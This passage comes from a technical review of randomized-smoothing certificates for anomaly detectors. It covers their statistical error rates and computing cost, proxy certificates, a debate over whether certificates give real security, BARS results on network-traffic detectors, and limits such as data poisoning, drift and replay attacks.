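Sampling errors also accumulate over a recording. Liu and colleagues allow an error rate of 0.001 per window, and the SMAP test data have 427,617 time steps. With one window per step, that rate permits about 430 false certificates (radii that are too large) on average.

The operator can fix this by dividing the error rate by the number of windows. If each window has an error rate of 0.001/427,617, the chance of any false certificate in the recording is at most 0.1%, whether or not the windows overlap. With 1,000 noisy copies, this correction reduces the largest possible radius only from 2.46σ to 2.06σ, or from 1.23 to 1.03 at σ = 0.5.

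### The cost of running it

The computation is harder to avoid. With 1,000 noisy copies per window, certifying the SMAP test data takes about 428 million passes through the model, or almost 12 hours at 10,000 passes per second. Running the copies in parallel on more hardware shortens this time, and moving the window several steps at a time leaves fewer windows to certify. Liu and colleagues name this overhead as a limitation of their method.

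*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a proxy certificate for classifiers, a quick test that takes less computation than a full certificate. The test could, for example, check whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the input is above a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the operator collects unlabelled calibration inputs and measures how often the test would approve an input whose prediction an attack could flip. The cutoff has to be strict enough to keep the rate of these false approvals below a chosen limit, even under attack.

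The table gives results for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with σ = 0.5 and a limit of 5%. The passes include the 50 that the classifier needs to choose a label.

| Method | Images certified | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, with smoothing for the images it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The savings come from replacing the guarantee for each input with a weaker one. The proxy guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are approved even though an attack has flipped their prediction. The rate can be higher for a particular calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't apply to individual classes or groups of inputs.

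This last point is serious for anomaly detection. If 4% of windows are anomalous, an attacker could hide every anomaly, the proxy could approve all of these decisions, and the 5% promise would still hold. The limit would have to be far below the anomaly rate. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration windows, and more to allow for attacks.

The calibration windows must also be exchangeable with future ones, meaning that the order of all the windows together carries no information. Overlapping windows from a slowly changing machine violate this condition. An operator could take widely spaced windows and recalibrate often, but the calibration data would still need to include anomalies at their usual rate.

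### Does a certificate make a detector secure?

*Position* mainly argues that a certificate measures how far the received input is from the nearest input with a different decision, but an attacker may already have altered the received input. Suppose a faulty window lies 0.6 from the decision boundary and an attacker moves it 1.0 straight across. The altered window can then get a certificate of up to 0.4 for "no alarm". An operator who takes the certificate as a sign of safety would be wrongly reassured.

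A good reply follows from the definition of threat in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. If the attacker can't change a window by more than r, and the received window has a certified radius above r, the detector would make the same decision on the original window. In the example, an operator who expected changes of up to 1.0 would not have trusted a radius of 0.4. Operators can therefore use the certificate to decide how to act on received data, accepting "no alarm" if the radius exceeds the assumed limit on the attacker's changes and otherwise sending someone to look.

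*Position* accepts that the decision is stable against an attacker with a known limit, but points out that the decision may still be wrong. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the operator can know the limit. Assuming that the operator can may be reasonable for an attacker who has to tamper with a physical object in front of a camera, but it is much less reasonable for an intruder in a plant's network, who can replace a sensor's readings with any numbers.

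*Position* also warns that certificates can help attackers narrow their search by revealing where an attack can't succeed. It therefore recommends restricting access to the radii. The word "certified" could also lead organizations to neglect other safeguards.

One objection, which the paper discusses, is that partial protection is still better than none. The paper's response is that a false sense of security could cancel the benefit, but this depends on how people behave, which the paper doesn't measure. A more direct response for anomaly detectors is that smoothing can make detection worse, as it did for TimesNet on WATER. An operator who used smoothing to get certificates would then have more missed faults or false alarms, even if no attacker ever appeared.

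A second objection is that current methods are research tools for specialists, who understand the limits. *Position* argues that people who don't understand them will also come to use these systems. It recommends that researchers compare how much computation the methods need, test them on realistic data and explain what a certified radius means for a given application.

### An applied case: network traffic

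*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies smoothing to three systems that analyze network traffic, two of which are relevant here. Kitsune trains a group of autoencoders on harmless traffic and scores new traffic by its reconstruction error. CADE uses an autoencoder to flag traffic that doesn't belong to any known class. BARS learns from training data how much noise to add to each feature, since packet sizes and delays have different units and distributions.

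The table compares BARS with smoothing that uses equal noise, and with CROWN-IBP, which bounds the network's outputs from its weights. Each cell gives the mean radius and the computing time. The times are for 1,000 inputs to Kitsune and 10,000 to CADE. The smoothing methods use 10,000 noisy copies per input.

| Method | Kitsune, Mirai data | Kitsune, SSDP-Flood data | CADE, harmless traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
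| Equal noise | 0.195 / 13 s | 0.782 / 14 s | 0.0088 / 5 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.281 / 194 s | 0.514 / 132 s | 0.0080 / 59 s |
| BARS | 0.421 / 20 s | 1.306 / 20 s | 0.0229 / 11 s |

BARS takes about 20 milliseconds per input for Kitsune and 1 millisecond for CADE on a single graphics card, so smoothing can be practical when the detector is small. The mean radius is a better measure than the one Liu and colleagues use because it counts a wrong decision as zero. But each radius is an average over features, so a weak feature can go unnoticed.

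Some of the radii reported for BARS may be too large. To save time, BARS replaces the normal curve Φ with a simpler S-shaped function when it constructs the noise. On the Mirai data, this raised the mean radius from 0.164 to 0.421. If BARS also uses the simpler function to calculate the radius, it will overstate some radii, because the two functions differ most in the tails, where large radii come from. For 10,000 unanimous copies at 99.9% confidence, the simpler function would give about 4.3 instead of 3.20.

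The main gap is that BARS doesn't certify inputs that Kitsune or CADE flags as anomalous. Wang and colleagues consider this unnecessary because such inputs usually lie far from the boundary. But an input that scores just above the threshold is close to the boundary, and its alarm is the easiest to silence. The certificates for accepted traffic can still help against evasion if the operator treats accepted inputs with a small radius as suspicious, as described above. Wang and colleagues list awareness of evasion attacks among the uses of BARS.

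Noise on numerical features also doesn't cover every way an attacker can alter traffic. For example, inserting dummy packets changes the sequence itself. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, addresses insertion as well as packet padding and added delays.

### Beyond the reach of any radius

All the certificates here take the trained detector and its threshold as given, so they offer no protection if an attacker has tampered with the training data. Suppose an operator sets γ at the 95th percentile of 1,000 validation scores, which leaves 50 windows above it. If an attacker adds 60 windows of a fault that scores about 5, the threshold rises to about 5. Faults that score 3 then pass as normal, and the detector may certify those decisions. *Position* also mentions model theft and backdoors, where an attacker trains a model to respond to a hidden signal.

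Drift causes a similar problem without an attacker. If a pump runs slightly warmer after a repair, the detector may raise an alarm on every window, and each alarm may have a large certified radius. A certificate only shows that the detector's decision is the same for nearby windows, so it can't reveal that the normal state has changed. The operator has to notice the change and reset the threshold or retrain the detector.

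The certificates also don't cover changes larger than the radius. With 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, changing one reading by 1.3 standard deviations already exceeds it. An intruder who replays an hour of recorded normal operation changes the data far more than that, and no detector that sees only these readings can distinguish the replay from a machine that is running normally.
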